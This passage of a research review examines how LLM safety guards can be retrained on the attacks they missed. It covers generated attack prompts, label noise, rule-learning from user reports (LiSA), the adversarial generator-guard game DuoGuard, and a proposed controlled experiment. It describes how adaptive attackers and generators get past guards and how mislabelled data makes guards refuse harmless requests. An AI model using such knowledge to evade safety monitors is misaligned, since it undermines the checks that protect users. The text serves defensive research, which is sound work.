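
Averaged over the original and altered strategies, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guard trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% of the time when it trained on the full set of generated prompts. Generating prompts can therefore help make up for having few misses to train on, provided that new attacks resemble old ones. Peng and colleagues chose the altered strategies in advance, and warn that attackers who know about the method may design attacks around it.

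A guard trained on generated examples may learn the writing style of the model that produced them. In an early version of HaloGuard's corrective data, one model wrote the safe answer in each pair and another wrote the unsafe one. After training on this data, the guard judged 88% of held-out pairs correctly, up from 13.9%, but its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues think this was partly because the guard had learned to tell the two models' styles apart. A guard trained on the output of one attack program could likewise learn that program's style and miss the same request when a person writes it.

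### Wrong labels among the misses

As with boosting, some of a guard's apparent errors are really labelling mistakes. Lenin and colleagues measured how many by reviewing 3,107 apparent errors that one version of their guard had made on the benchmarks. About 67% were genuine errors, 19% involved a wrong benchmark label, and 18% came from a difference between the benchmark's policy and their own. (Some errors had two causes.)

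If training then removed half of the genuine errors and left everything else unchanged, wrong labels would make up about 29% of what remained. Lenin and colleagues removed the mislabelled cases and policy disagreements before generating new data. Such a review is practical for a few thousand errors and may be one of the most useful steps a developer can take.

In *LiSA*, Kim, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) tested another remedy, waiting for more evidence. LiSA leaves the guard itself unchanged and adds written rules to its instructions. A larger language model writes the rules from mistakes that users report. Some rules are general, while others cover small groups of similar cases that have different correct answers.

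LiSA applies a general rule only once a cautious estimate of how often the rule is right reaches 0.55. The estimate is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + s, 1 + c) distribution, where s is the number of reports that support the rule and c is the number that contradict it. With no contradicting reports, a rule needs five supporting ones, because four give an estimate of 0.549 and five give 0.607.

Kim and colleagues simulated five to ten days of requests, mostly about privacy, to a guard for AI agents. Each method learned only from its own mistakes. They then repeated the test with some of the reported labels flipped. The table shows average F1 scores on separate test cases.

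| Method | No labels flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard without updates | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| Looks up similar past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| Turns reports into general rules at once | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

General rules helped most when reports were accurate but degraded most when reports were wrong, because one bad report can affect many later decisions. Requiring LiSA to wait for evidence prevented much of the damage. Without that requirement, it scored 0.854 with 20% of labels flipped.

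This simulation probably understates the problem. It included only reports of cases the guard had got wrong, so the share of wrong labels stayed at 10% or 20% however good the guard became. In practice, users also complain about correct decisions, and those complaints make up more of the total as real mistakes become rarer. Waiting for repeated reports is also risky when the guard misses attacks, because a developer who needs five reports before acting may let five attacks through.

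Generated attacks can have wrong labels too. One prompt that Peng and colleagues generated was supposed to ask for a bomb made from household items, but it asked for a device to warn a community of an emergency. Training a guard to block such prompts teaches it to refuse harmless requests.

### Misses go out of date

Once a new guard blocks the attacks it trained on, an adaptive adversary has to use others. The developer's collection then consists of attacks that no longer work. The new attacks can be very different, as they were for Alotaibi and Ahmed's strong guard, whose misses on two kinds of attack barely overlapped.

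The developer therefore needs to attack the updated stack and collect what gets through. Attacking the new guard alone would be less useful. In the budget example, it catches only 30% of the attacks it hasn't trained on, so a search would find many misses, but the first guard already blocks most of them. Dbouk and Shanbhag repeatedly attacked the whole ensemble while training image classifiers, but nobody has shown that guards need this too.

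*Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to training guards on each other's misses. Its method, DuoGuard, trains a guard and an attack generator against each other. In each round, the generator rewrites labelled examples, both harmful and harmless, in a chosen language. The developer adds the examples the guard misclassifies to its training set, then retrains it from scratch on everything collected so far, which limits forgetting. The developer then trains the generator to produce more examples like the misclassified ones.

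This reward creates a risk of wrong labels, because the generator can easily "fool" the guard by turning a harmful prompt into a harmless one that keeps its harmful label. DuoGuard therefore uses a language model to rate each new prompt and discards those whose rating doesn't match the label. The generator started from this same model, so the ratings may share some of the generator's mistakes.

DuoGuard, which has 0.5 billion parameters, averaged an F1 of 74.9% on six English benchmarks. The best rival, LlamaGuard 3, has 8 billion parameters and averaged 63.4%. But DuoGuard's original data included the training portions of two of the benchmarks, and LlamaGuard 3 did better on two of the others.

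The first round of generated data helped most in French, German and Spanish. Only 13% of that data was in English, compared with 81% of the original data, so the guard may have improved simply because it saw more text in those languages. Deng and colleagues do not compare training on the guard's errors with training on an equal number of randomly chosen generated examples, so their results do not show how much selecting the errors contributed.

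They also prove that an idealised version of the game has an equilibrium, a point at which neither side can do better by changing alone. At that point the guard has the lowest possible average loss against that generator, but it does not necessarily catch everything. A penalty keeps the generator close to its original behaviour, and the proof that training reaches the equilibrium requires the penalty's strength, β, to be more than eight times the number of different texts the generator could write. A penalty that strong would stop the generator from adapting meaningfully. The experiments used a β of 0.01, so the convergence proof does not apply to them.

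Neither DuoGuard nor the other three update methods faced a new attacker after the final update.

| Method | What changes | Evidence on false refusals | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Response | One guard, fine-tuned | Slight rise on ordinary chats | Attack variants chosen in advance |
| AdaptiveGuard | One guard, updated prompt by prompt | Only a combined F1 score | New prompts with the same disguises |
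| LiSA | Rules added to one fixed guard | Only combined scores | Fixed test cases |
| DuoGuard | One guard, retrained each round | Only F1 scores | Fixed benchmarks |

These results show that guards can learn quickly from new examples, but not how long an attacker needs to get round the updated guard. Lenin and colleagues describe a weekly routine closer to what a developer would need. Testers attack a stack with both its input guard and its output guard running, then trace each successful attack to the guard that should have stopped it.

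### Can one model learn another guard's errors?

Training on misses also assumes that a guard's errors follow patterns that another model can learn. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested this by training models to predict whether a guard's decision was right. It used 13 datasets, including jailbreaks and harmless requests, and tested each model only on a dataset it had not seen.

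The table shows how many percentage points accuracy would rise if the developer reversed every decision that the second model labeled wrong. Phi-4 and Llama were fine-tuned, while GPT-5.4, a much larger model, was given only ten examples. The GPT-5.4 column shows the best result from three prompting methods.

| Guard | Guard's own accuracy | Llama (8 billion parameters) | Phi-4 (14 billion) | GPT-5.4 |
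|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | +6.0 | +14.8 | +25.8 |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | −2.3 | +8.2 | +11.2 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 69% | −0.9 | +6.8 | +13.6 |

A second model can therefore find errors on unfamiliar data, but it helped the two better guards less, and a weaker second model made them slightly worse. GPT-5.4 may be better than the guards at recognising harm without having learned anything about their particular errors. Under a veto, the developer could use only the corrections that turn a pass into a block. These would still cover most of the guards' errors, because the guards missed 46% to 59% of harmful inputs and flagged 10% or less of harmless ones.

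Faulkner and colleagues did not test whether retraining the guard on the same data would have helped more. Lenin and colleagues came closer to testing this. Their original guard had an average F1 of 72.8%. In an early round, a copy trained further on the corrective data scored 69.1%, and a guard retrained on the old and new data together scored 70.7%. They got a large improvement only by averaging the weights of the original and corrected guards into a single model. The released version scores 83.6%.

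The paper reports that the corrected guard makes different errors from the original, which is what a stack needs, but it does not test the two together under a veto. The averaged guard did worse on one of the six benchmarks, WildGuardTest, where its miss rate rose from 28.7% to 30.1%. A veto with the original guard's threshold unchanged would have prevented any rise. Some of the corrective data also came from the guard's failures on the same benchmarks, so the final score probably overstates how well the method works on new material.

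### The missing comparison

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains one guard on another's misses and compares the resulting stack with a single guard retrained on the same amount of data. AI companies may have run one privately. A useful experiment would have at least four arms, each with the same number of new examples.

| Arm | Guards in use | New training examples |
|---|---|---|
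| Retrained guard | One | The first guard's misses, added to its original data |
| Larger retrained guard | One, with as much computing as two | The same |
| Stack trained on misses | The first guard and a new one | The first guard's misses |
| Stack trained on ordinary attacks | The first guard and a new one | Attacks chosen whether or not the first guard caught them |

The experiment could run as follows.

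1. Attack the first guard with several methods and have people check the label of every miss. Keep some techniques out of the training data entirely.
2. Train all four arms, with similar harmless prompts to match the harmful ones.
3. Set the thresholds so that every arm refuses the same share of harmless traffic, such as 0.1%, on data not used for training.
4. Attack each arm afresh. Give every attacker the same number of queries and full knowledge of the design.
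5. Replay the old attacks to count any that work again.
6. Collect new misses from each arm and repeat for several rounds. Keep one extra copy of the miss-trained stack that trains only on the original misses, to test whether they go out of date.

The main outcome would be the share of harmful requests for which the attacker gets a harmful answer. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 7%, the experiment would need about 1,350 independent requests per arm, far more than the 100 that Alotaibi and Ahmed used. Using the same requests in every arm would reduce that number. Each arm would also need several training runs and several searches, because the results of both vary by chance.

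If the stack trained on misses beat the one trained on ordinary attacks, the choice to train on misses would matter. If the two stacks did equally well and both beat the retrained guards, the benefit would come simply from having a second guard. If a retrained guard did as well as either stack, the result would match Viola and Jones's small experiment with face detectors. The developer would then have little reason to add a guard, except to save computing or to be sure of still catching the attacks that the first guard catches.
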